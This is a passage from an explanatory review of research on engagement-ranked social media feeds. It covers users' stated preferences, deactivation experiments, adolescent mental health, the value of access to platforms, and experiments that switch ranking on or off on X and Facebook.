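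An advantage of 0.06 SD looks even smaller given that the algorithm picked from a large pool, while the chronological feed showed only the most recent tweets. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a ranking score with a correlation of only 0.2 with users' ratings would find ten posts among 1,000 that beat the average by about 0.5 SD. A gain of 0.06 SD would imply a correlation of about 0.02. The true correlation is probably higher, because the chronological tweets weren't an average sample of the pool. They came from accounts each user had chosen, while the algorithm also drew on strangers' tweets. Still, the comparison suggests that users' choices of whom to follow contributed more than the algorithm did to finding tweets they wanted.

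The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Each rating session captured a single moment. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people follow accounts it has shown them and users learn to write what it promotes. The study may therefore understate how much engagement ranking has changed what people read.

### A feed built from people's own ratings

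If users dislike what the algorithm picks, the obvious remedy is to rank by their ratings. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the tweets they had collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random.

The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of that drop came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Users' choices had therefore made their feeds calmer partly by showing them less from people who disagreed with them. The researchers found no significant difference between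 the two feeds in how users felt about either side.

This trade-off may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the new feed amplified much less of that hostility and didn't show people more of their own side. A three-point scale produces many ties, so a tie-breaking rule can change a feed substantially without overriding anyone's clear preferences. The pool of tweets was also tiny, and half of it came from engagement ranking. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if there had been more to choose from.

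### Why replies pull the feed away from people's values

Milli and colleagues don't explain why software trained on users' behaviour would pick political tweets that users disapprove of. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar mismatch on X to users' replies. The researchers recruited the 715 American users mentioned earlier, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and collected both their algorithmic "For You" feeds and their feeds of followed accounts.

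The participants also filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers 19 values such as tolerance, humility, dominance and hedonism. The researchers scored the posts on the same 19 values and compared the scores with each person's answers. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), 404 Media's article on the paper, reports that posts from followed accounts tended to reflect what users said they valued, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to go against it.

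People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values but replied to posts that clashed with them, so likes and reposts didn't cause this. Suppose a user likes fifteen posts by friends and replies to one press release from a politician she can't stand. If the ranking gives the reply much more weight than the likes, it will show her more posts by that politician for her to object to.

The researchers wrote in Stuff that the misalignment of amplified content was more than four times as high for Democrats as for Republicans, and they attributed the gap to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. It is unclear why Democrats object more. Epstein told 404 Media that X may carry more right-wing content, or that the two groups may react differently to disagreement, but he didn't want to speculate much further.

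This study was observational, so the researchers didn't alter anyone's replies to see how the feed responded. But X's own documents support their account, since the weights Twitter published in 2023 were far higher for a reply than for a like. It is less clear that the clash of values amounts to disapproval. The questionnaire measured what people care about in life, not which posts they wanted to see. Someone who values tolerance may want to know what intolerant politicians are doing. Epstein guessed that many people care about seeing diverse content, and conceded that this may not be among the 19 values. Milli and colleagues asked people about the tweets directly, so their study is better evidence of disapproval, though the X study is better evidence of what causes the mismatch.

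Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university institute that partly funded the work, describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This is too broad, because likes and reposts are also engagement, and users were less likely to like or repost content they disagreed with.

Bier said the study's description was "no longer true" after X's boost for predicted replies to friends' posts. He had announced that change as a way to make friends more visible. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* quotes him as saying the old arrangement had left the reply section "feeling more like a battleground with people you don't recognize".

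For strangers' posts, a predicted reply still counts ten times as much as a like, so a provocative post by a stranger keeps its points but faces stronger competition from friends' posts. A user with few mutual follows would notice little difference. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of a later release, describes a more direct measure. X labels posts that push people to reply and, according to its notes on the code, doesn't count predicted replies to them. Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched this on. The measure also seems aimed at authors who solicit replies, so it may miss posts such as a politician's press release, which can infuriate people without asking for a response.

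### Curating a feed by hand

People can also show what they want by building a feed themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 do this after a survey designed to detect when they acted against their stated wishes.

In the survey, people had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then saw eight other posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them based on how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones but reacted to both about equally. Kim and colleagues counted someone as having a gap if they reacted to low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none. Of the 38 people who reached this test, 34 had a gap. The researchers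 wanted to interview people about the gap, so they dropped the other four, and the later results describe only people who had shown one.

In the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative), decided what values that person's news feed should serve, and arranged or discarded 15 posts accordingly. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. They also shuffled the posts at random many times and measured how closely the random feeds matched the engagement ranking.

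The participants' feeds matched the engagement ranking less closely than the random feeds did, by about 0.67 SD. If engagement were unrelated to what participants valued, the two sets of feeds should have matched it about equally well. Participants instead tended to choose posts that ranked lower for engagement, at least among these posts. The researchers had deliberately included conspiracy pages and hyper-partisan sites alongside reputable outlets, so participants had plenty of posts to reject. The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, so the study doesn't test a personalized feed like X's, which might have included livelier posts that these participants would have gladly chosen.

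Some participants chose posts much as an engagement ranking would. Two did so deliberately, thinking like a social media company and picking posts that would keep people on the site. Another two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up choosing controversial posts. Asking people like this second pair about their values wouldn't be enough, because they would also need help telling which posts fit those values.

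The results on political balance differ from those of Milli and colleagues. The young adults mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as evenly as the engagement ranking did, and balance was one of the values they discussed most. In Milli and colleagues' study, Twitter users rating tweets for themselves mostly excluded the other political side. The two studies used different pools of content and different participants, but they also asked different questions. People may recommend more balanced news to someone else than they would choose for themselves.

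### What people think of algorithmic feeds in general

Surveys of the wider public are less detailed. In a 2026 poll, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. Compared with Americans overall, these users were 8 points less likely to prefer chronological feeds but 18 points more likely to prefer algorithmic ones, partly because fewer of them had no preference.

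The pattern among heavy users has at least three possible explanations. People may use social media more because they enjoy algorithmic feeds. Heavy users may also have come to like what they see every day, which is how *Feed social* (2026), from the Italian news channel Sky TG24, interprets the poll. Or heavy users may differ in age from other users, since Sky TG24 also reports a strong link between age and the preference for chronological order. A single survey can't show which of these explanations are correct, and the second is another instance of the problem of changed tastes.

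People are clearer about what they think platforms shouldn't promote. Rathje and colleagues, in *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, surveyed 511 Americans matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents thought that divisive posts, negative posts and moral outrage tend to go viral but shouldn't. This fits the low ratings that Twitter users gave to the political tweets the algorithm selected. The survey doesn't show that respondents disliked their own feeds, because people can think a platform is bad for public debate and still enjoy what it shows them.

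Americans are fairly evenly divided on how social media affects their own lives. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 American citizens, 35% called the effect positive, 30% negative and 32% neither. For smartphones, 65% called the effect positive and 13% negative.

### Approval of the time spent

People can like the posts in a feed and still regret how long they spent on them. The woman on the train might enjoy every video but wish she had stopped after ten minutes. YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies* found that nine in ten Britons use social media and that almost half want to cut back.

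In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song went beyond asking people about their app use and tested whether they would limit it. They studied about 2,000 American smartphone users in 2020 and randomly gave some of them a tool for limiting their future time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Setting a limit was optional, but over twelve weeks people with the tool used these apps about 16% less than people without it. Someone content with her own use would have no reason to limit it in advance, so the economists took this as evidence of a self-control problem that people partly recognize.

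Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also paid a randomly chosen group to cut their use for about three weeks. This group kept using the apps less after the payments ended, which suggests that use builds a habit and that a break weakens it. The researchers fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on these apps. The estimate is higher than the 16% reduction partly because people underestimate their own self-control problems and so set looser limits than they need. In the two-selves model, a 31% share amounts to about four and a half unwanted posts for every ten wanted ones.

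The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the experiment took place during the first months of the pandemic. The estimate also includes web browsing and covers everything that makes the apps hard to put down, such as notifications and messages from friends. The feed's ranking is only one of these causes. By the same estimate, people would have chosen about two thirds of their use even with full self-control.

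### Is behaviour a better guide than what people say?

A defender of engagement ranking can object that all these answers describe who people would like to be. It is easy to tell a researcher that you want accurate news, less anger and fewer hours online, but people keep spending their time scrolling. Twitter users could switch to the chronological feed, yet in the company's own experiments people spent more time with the algorithmic one. A defender can also point to the contrast between the balanced feeds that young adults built for fictional users and the one-sided ones that Twitter users built for themselves, which shows how much more high-minded people can be when asked what somebody ought to read.

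But participants in the Twitter study don't seem to have chosen their ratings to impress the researchers. They could have tried to look good by rejecting attacks on their political opponents, but they generally kept them. They also rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were condemning the algorithm for show. They complained mainly about political tweets, where the algorithm had added the most anger.

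The objection also assumes that all behaviour reveals the same preferences. On X, users' likes and reposts matched their declared values, but their replies didn't. A company that relies on behaviour rather than words still has to choose which behaviour to count, and the idea of revealed preference gives it no reason to give replies the most weight. An angry reply does reveal a preference, but the user may have wanted to win the argument, or wished the post had never appeared.

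Setting a limit on an app, muting an author and pressing "not interested" are also behaviour. People who restrict their own future use give something up to act on what they say, and this is the best evidence that their wish to cut back is more than an aspiration. The objection is stronger against general opinion polls, where respondents may never have compared the two kinds of feed. It is also a good reason not to assume that people regret most of their scrolling, an assumption the 31% estimate doesn't support.

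Each measure is therefore useful for a different decision. A company can use ratings of individual posts to check whether people want its top-ranked posts, though rating twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling past them, and someone who rates each post highly may not have wanted all of them. Time limits show whether people want to spend less time on the feed, but not which posts to drop. Replies reliably show what provokes a response. A questionnaire about values can help identify a feed that has drifted from what its user cares about, as long as nobody assumes that people only want to read things they agree with.

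Stated preferences are scarce, so Milli and colleagues describe an approach that uses passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want. A company could survey a small share of its users, learn which clicks and pauses go along with approval, and apply the result to everyone. It would need to ask fewer questions, but its feed would still miss whatever people's answers leave out, including their own interest in sometimes hearing from the other side.

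## Does using these platforms make people worse off?

Researchers test whether a platform makes people worse off by paying a random group of users to leave it and comparing their mood with that of users who stay. These experiments remove the whole feed and other features such as notifications, so they can't show how much of any harm comes from the ranking.

### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Compared with a control group, those who deactivated spent less time online and more time with family and friends and watching television alone. Their subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 SD, in a sample of about 1,600. They also knew less about the news, held less polarized political views, and kept using Facebook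 less after the experiment ended.

Two of the same economists then led a much larger study with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest, the control group, got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the study measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Because both groups were paid to take a break, it was less likely that one would report feeling better just because it thought it should.

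Before and after the experiment, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On an index of the three answers, people who stayed off Facebook scored 0.060 SD better than the control group, and people who stayed off Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. A gain of 0.060 SD would move a user from the middle of the distribution to just above the 52nd percentile. The average effect across both platforms is equivalent to about 4% of people moving up one step on the survey's scale, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is less certain because it is no longer significant after correcting for the 61 outcomes tested.

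Seven earlier experiments had found a larger benefit on average, with a weighted mean of 0.11 SD. Their estimates ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial with 151 people to 0.47 SD in one with 140. Small studies are easier to publish when their results are striking, so the lower figures from the large study are probably closer to the truth for adults.

| Experiment | Comparison | People in the analysis | Duration | Gain in well-being from leaving (SD) |
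|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Leaving or staying | 1,637 | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | Six weeks off or one | 17,802 | 5 extra weeks | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | Six weeks off or one | 13,480 | 5 extra weeks | 0.041 |
| Seven earlier experiments, including Facebook 2018 | Leaving or staying | 130 to 1,955 each | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.11 |

A small effect could mean that these platforms do little harm, or that people replaced them with something similar. Data from tracking software on some participants' phones supports the second explanation. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on apps altogether. People who left Instagram didn't measurably reduce their total app use. They moved to TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps. If TikTok affected mood exactly as Instagram does, swapping one for the other would have no effect on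 mood even if both did serious harm.

Heavy users didn't gain significantly more from leaving than lighter users did. This is a little surprising, because if every minute on Facebook did some harm, those who gave up the most time should have benefited most. But the subgroup estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. The clearest hint of a vulnerable group came from Instagram, where leaving helped women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group. On Facebook, people over 35 seemed to gain more than younger users. The researchers hadn't preregistered these comparisons, so both patterns need testing in new data.

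The experiment's results apply best to people who are willing to leave. Meta showed its invitation to 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1% completed the study. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble the platform's regular users in race, party, education and platform use, but they couldn't correct for differences they didn't observe. They left out minors, light users and anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to quit. That last group may include both the people who get the most out of Facebook and the people most hooked on it, so it is hard to tell whether excluding them raises or lowers the estimate. Participants' friends also stayed on the platform, and the effects might be quite different if everyone quit together.

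### Facebook's arrival on campus

Facebook opened to American colleges group by group in 2004 and 2005. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this rollout as a natural experiment, using data from a long-running survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. For example, if scores fell by 0.10 SD at the colleges with Facebook and by 0.015 SD at the others, the method would attribute the 0.085 SD difference to Facebook.

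Facebook's arrival at a college lowered students' mental health by an estimated 0.085 standard deviations. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The method accounts for lasting differences between colleges, which is important because Facebook started at Harvard and reached selective colleges first, but it doesn't account for other changes that happened to affect the early colleges at the same time. Because whole campuses got access at once, the estimate includes any effect on students who never opened an account, which is an advantage over the deactivation experiments.

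The researchers found signs that Facebook harmed students by encouraging them to compare themselves unfavorably with others. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so an engagement-optimized feed can't have been the cause. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on the paper, points out that the site also lacked general photo sharing. Profiles and lists of friends were apparently enough to make some students feel worse. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm people without a ranked feed, but weak evidence about today's feeds.

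### Meta's own test

Meta ran its own deactivation test, Project Mercury, which became widely known in November 2025 through a court filing by plaintiffs suing the company. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Fast Company. The filing alleges that Meta then shut down the project, kept the results to itself and told Congress that it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes a staff researcher who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

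According to Legal Reader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the study was a pilot designed to overcome "expectation effects" and that Meta stopped because it hadn't done so. People who quit Facebook know they have quit, and if they have heard that Facebook is bad for them, they may say they feel better whether or not they do. Every deactivation study has this weakness, because there is no placebo for quitting Facebook. But according to the filing, some Meta staff rejected this explanation of the results.

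The underlying documents were not public when Reuters reported on the filing, so outsiders couldn't check how large the effects were or how well Meta had measured them. Mercury therefore adds little to the scientific evidence. The published experiments found effects in the same direction and reported them in far more detail, and Meta employees co-wrote the paper on the largest one. The allegations are more relevant to whether Meta was honest about what it knew.

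### Teenagers

Much of the public worry is about people who were too young to take part in the 2020 experiment. Most of the evidence about them comes from studies that follow teenagers over time without changing what they do.

In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2026) had 479 Dutch teenagers aged 14 to 18 keep a daily diary of their social media use, well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends for 100 days. About 60% of the teenagers scored lower on at least two of the three measures when they used social media more, and higher on none. Another 13.6% had mixed results, such as feeling closer to friends but worse about themselves. Use of TikTok, YouTube and, to a slightly lesser extent, Instagram was generally associated with lower scores, while use of Snapchat and WhatsApp was more often associated with higher scores or no change.

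TikTok, YouTube and Instagram rely heavily on recommendations, while teenagers use Snapchat and WhatsApp largely to talk to friends. If recommended content does the damage, use of the first group should be linked to worse well-being than use of the second. *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* (Bernard, 2026) raises another possibility that would produce the same pattern, which is that teenagers scroll more on bad days and message their friends more on good ones. The diaries can't show which explanation is right.

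An earlier Dutch study, *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), found a much more positive result. It surveyed teenagers six times a day for a week. After passive use, meaning looking at content without posting, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. Perhaps scrolling lifts mood briefly without improving the day as a whole. The platforms may also have changed between the studies.

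Both studies suggest that teenagers differ a good deal. *Person-Specific Media Effects*, by Valkenburg, Beyens and colleagues, reports standardized associations between social media use and well-being that range from −0.30 to +0.35 across individuals. Noise alone would produce some spread of this kind. The 100-day study collected about 92 entries per teenager, and a correlation based on that many entries has a standard error of about 0.1. Even if social media affected nobody, the most extreme of 479 such correlations would be around −0.3 and +0.3. But noise should produce good and bad patterns equally often, so it can't explain why the bad ones were so much more common in the diaries.

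Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, pooled 153 longitudinal studies of children and teenagers, 69 of which covered social media. The correlation between social media use and later depression was 0.09, so a teenager whose use was 1 SD above average would score about 0.09 SD higher on depression. The correlation was 0.11 for self-injurious thoughts and behavior and −0.14 for self-perception, so heavier users later thought somewhat less of themselves. Results differed widely between studies. Teague and colleagues compare these associations in size to those for physical inactivity and unhealthy diet.

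Measuring use before depression doesn't establish that use caused it. Suppose unhappy teenagers use social media more, with a correlation of 0.15, and depression in one year has a correlation of 0.6 with depression in the next. Use in the first year would then have a correlation of 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 with depression in the second year, even if it had no effect. Researchers can deal with this by controlling for depression at the start, but only about 21% of the pooled effects came from analyses that did so. The association with depression was also 0.10 weaker when clinicians or researchers assessed the teenagers than when teenagers rated themselves, a difference about as large as the average association.

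When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to data from their large experiment on adults, the estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. The true effect on teenagers could therefore be larger than 0.09 SD as well as smaller.

### The dispute over the decline in adolescent mental health

In *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes*, a chapter of the annual World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media isn't reasonably safe for the adolescents who use it. They separately argue that its rapid adoption in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the increase in mental illness in many Western countries by the middle of the decade. They draw on surveys of young people, parents, teachers and clinicians, on companies' internal documents,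 and on correlational studies, experiments and natural experiments.

Their safety claim doesn't require a large average effect on mood. Some of the harms they discuss, such as cyberbullying and sextortion (blackmail with intimate images), are severe but affect a minority of users. If 2% of users lost 2 SD of well-being and everyone else lost nothing, the average would fall by only 0.04 SD, about the size of the effect in the Instagram experiment. A product that did this to children would be dangerous, but its average effect would look almost harmless. Experiments on individuals may also miss what happens when a whole school moves its social life online, because a teenager who quits alone still has classmates who are on their phones.

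Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers argue that causation may run the other way, with troubled teenagers turning to social media. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression at a Later Time?*, a reply in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, presents three longitudinal studies in which use predicts later problems.

Britain's #BeeWell study supports the critics. Its researchers surveyed the same pupils once a year from age 12–13 to age 14–15 and tested whether those who used social media more than was usual for them then had worse mental health than was usual for them. PsyPost's *New large study finds little evidence that social media and gaming cause poor mental health* gives the researchers' account of the results. Comparing pupils with themselves removes the influence of family background and other lasting differences between pupils. But annual surveys can miss harms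 that come and go within weeks. The comparison also misses any damage from steady heavy use, because pupils whose use is high every year show no change to measure.

The critics' best argument against the historical claim is geographical. *Happiness and social media* (2026), the executive summary of the World Happiness Report, reports that young people's happiness has fallen sharply in North America and Western Europe. Elsewhere it has not declined relative to adults' happiness, although social media is equally common. In Western Europe and the English-speaking countries, social media use is more strongly linked to how people rate their lives, but the World Happiness Report (2026) concludes that this doesn't account for the large drops there.

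The report also finds that among girls in the UK and Ireland, the difference in life satisfaction between those with a high and a low sense of belonging at school is four times as large as the difference between light and heavy social media users. Across 47 countries, it is six times as large. These are also correlations, so they are open to the same doubts as the ones Haidt and Rausch use. Social media could also contribute to a low sense of belonging at school.

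Researchers could better test the safety claim by randomly assigning whole schools or groups of friends to stay off social media for most of a year. Clinicians would assess depression, and researchers would count rare severe harms separately from average mood. If groups that left together did no better than groups that stayed, Haidt and Rausch's position would be much weaker.

Bans on social media for teenagers, such as Australia's, can help test the claim that social media worsened adolescents' mental health in the 2010s, because they roughly reverse Facebook's expansion to colleges and countries are adopting them at different times. If adolescents' mental health improves soon after each ban and not in countries still without one, that would support the claim. A well-enforced ban that changed nothing over several years would count against it, although removing a technology may not undo the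 effects of introducing it.

The two sides also disagree about who should have to prove what. NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment*, a summary from Haidt and Rausch's university, argues that waiting for "definitive proof" stalls the debate. On this view, social media is like a toy that a parent may reasonably keep from a child without proof that it is dangerous. Someone who thinks teenagers get real benefits from social media has reason to ask for stronger evidence before a government takes it away. Better estimates would narrow this disagreement but probably wouldn't end it.

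### What access is worth to users

People who leave Facebook feel slightly better on average, yet the median user in the 2018 experiment asked for about $100 to stay away for four weeks. Economists normally treat such a sum as the benefit a person gets from a product, which would make Facebook very valuable for a free service.

Users may value Facebook for things that a question about mood doesn't measure, such as news and invitations. They may also be wrong about how they would feel without it. People who had been off Facebook for four weeks put a lower value on it afterwards, which is some evidence for the second explanation. Allcott and colleagues took this as a sign that conventional valuations may overstate Facebook's benefits.

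Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a further problem with these valuations. In experiments with real money at stake, they measured how much college students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it, and how the students would value having everyone at their college deactivate, themselves included. The 2023 version of the paper reports that users wanted $59 to leave TikTok by themselves and $47 to leave Instagram, but would have paid $28 and $10 for everyone to leave.

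Taking a college without the platform as zero, these averages imply the following values for a typical user.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the college uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$87 | −$57 |

Once a student's classmates are on Instagram, joining them improves her position from −$57 to −$10, relative to a world without Instagram. She is right to value her account at $47, but she would still prefer that Instagram didn't exist. Usage figures and ordinary valuations reflect only that $47 gain. They count her relief at not being left out as a benefit of Instagram, even though Instagram's popularity created that risk.

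The students had never seen their whole college give up Instagram, so they had to imagine it, and some may have answered as a protest against technology companies. By the 2023 estimates, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed, but many others were glad to have it. Any product that is unpleasant to be without when everyone else has it could create the same trap, even without a ranked feed.

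### Small averages and different standards

Leaving one of these platforms for about a month improves adults' mood by roughly 0.04 to 0.09 SD. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, according to a review of 419 trials that Allcott and colleagues use as a benchmark. Few people would notice a change as small as the one from leaving Facebook. The total effect across a population could still matter, as the Happier Lives Institute argues about an effect of 0.09 SD in a passage summarized in WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026). A government considering regulation has reason to care about that total, but a user deciding whether to quit has more reason to care about the effect on people like her.

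Nobody can yet reliably tell her which group she belongs to. The Dutch researchers checked whether age, gender or a clear sense of self predicted how a teenager would fare, and found no statistically reliable differences. Young women on Instagram are the best candidate for a higher-risk group, based on one exploratory result.

Most of the experiments measure well-being as a hedonist would, by how often people said they felt happy, depressed or anxious. The amounts of money people demand to leave a platform fit preference theories better. But a student can want to keep her account and also want Instagram to disappear, and a preference theorist has to decide which of these wants counts for more. An objective list theorist would care about other results of the 2018 experiment. People without Facebook spent more time with friends and family but knew less about the news, so by that standard leaving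 made them worse off in one way, even though it made them happier.

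## How much of the effect comes from the ranking itself?

People who leave Facebook escape its ranking, but also its notifications, comparisons with former classmates and the temptation to look at a phone at midnight. Those would all remain if Facebook listed posts newest first. Facebook seems to have harmed some college students even before it had a feed.

The deactivation experiments reveal little about the effect of ranking. Let a be the effect on a user's mood of having Facebook with a chronological feed, compared with not having Facebook. Let b be the further effect of ranking that feed by engagement. A deactivation experiment measures only a + b, which was about −0.06 SD in the large 2020 study. The ranking might contribute nothing (a = −0.06, b = 0). It might do more harm than the total suggests, partly offset by the benefit of contact with friends (a = +0.04, b = −0.10). Or it might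 make an unpleasant platform more bearable (a = −0.10, b = +0.04).

To measure b, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change only the feed. Part of b may come from the extra time people spend on a more engaging feed. If the woman from the train scrolls in bed for another half hour because of the ranking, the sleep she loses counts as an effect of the ranking.

### Returning to the chronological feed

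Researchers working with Meta made an early attempt during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and left others with the usual ranked one. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change. Companion experiments that reduced reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, didn't change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

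Guess and colleagues also found that the chronological feed showed people more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Meta's ranking had apparently been demoting some untrustworthy posts and promoting some uncivil ones. The effect of ranking therefore depends on how a particular company ranks posts, so a result from Facebook in 2020 may not apply to X.

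*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's cooperation. X let users choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. The researchers paid active American users to stay on a randomly chosen tab for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and a quarter the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

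| Outcome | Switching the ranking on (SD) | Switching the ranking off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
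| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other. Switching the ranking on had statistically significant effects on engagement and on all the policy and news attitudes, but not on affective polarization or well-being. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on anything in the table.

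The published P-values imply a 95% range in which switching the ranking off improved well-being by at most about 0.03 SD. Switching it on could have reduced well-being by as much as 0.10 SD, about the size of the gain from leaving Facebook in 2018. The second estimate is less precise because it is based on about 1,200 participants, compared with about 3,760 for the first. About 15% of participants said they hadn't mostly kept to their assigned feed, so the effects of actually using it could be somewhat larger than these limits.

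### Why switching the ranking off didn't reverse its effects

If switching the ranking off had undone the effect of switching it on, the combined measure of attitudes would have moved by −0.12 SD. The data are consistent with a change between about −0.03 and +0.06 SD, so a full reversal is very unlikely.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. In the ranked feed, posts by news organizations were 58% less common and posts by political activists 27% more common than in the chronological one. Conservative posts were about 20% more common, and liberal posts only 3%. People who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept following the same accounts.

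A user who tries the ranked feed may discover an activist there and follow him, and his posts will then appear in her chronological feed when she switches back. The researchers found this pattern in the recorded feeds. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, those who spent seven weeks on the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who never switched. The comparison relies on the small group who ran the extension at the end of the study, but there was no such difference before the experiment began.

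People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who accepted X's default. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The researchers found similar results after reweighting the two groups to match on such traits, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. The account-following explanation is more convincing because it also predicts what people's feeds would contain, and the recordings match that prediction.

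This mechanism, which occurred on a real platform, resembles the change in tastes that theorists have simulated. But users' tastes may not have changed, since a user who follows an activist may have found someone she would always have liked. The shift in political attitudes suggests that more than discovery took place, at least among Republicans and independents, who seem to account for most of that shift.

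The asymmetry also makes the Meta study less reassuring. Guess and colleagues took the ranking away from people who had been using it, which corresponds to the right-hand column of the table. If Facebook's ranking had changed people's attitudes years earlier through the accounts and pages they followed, the experiment could easily have missed that change.

### Ranking by another standard

Newest-first order is only one alternative to ranking by engagement. A browser extension can intercept the posts a platform sends and rearrange them before they appear on the screen. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did this with X's "For You" feed in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Each time a participant loaded the feed, the extension received 35 posts, including five advertisements, and identified the political ones. It then moved posts expressing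 antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents down for one group and up for another.

After ten days, affective polarization had fallen by about 2 points on a 100-point scale among people with less hostile feeds. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that participants knew their feeds would change but not in which direction, so they were less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People with less hostile feeds also spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

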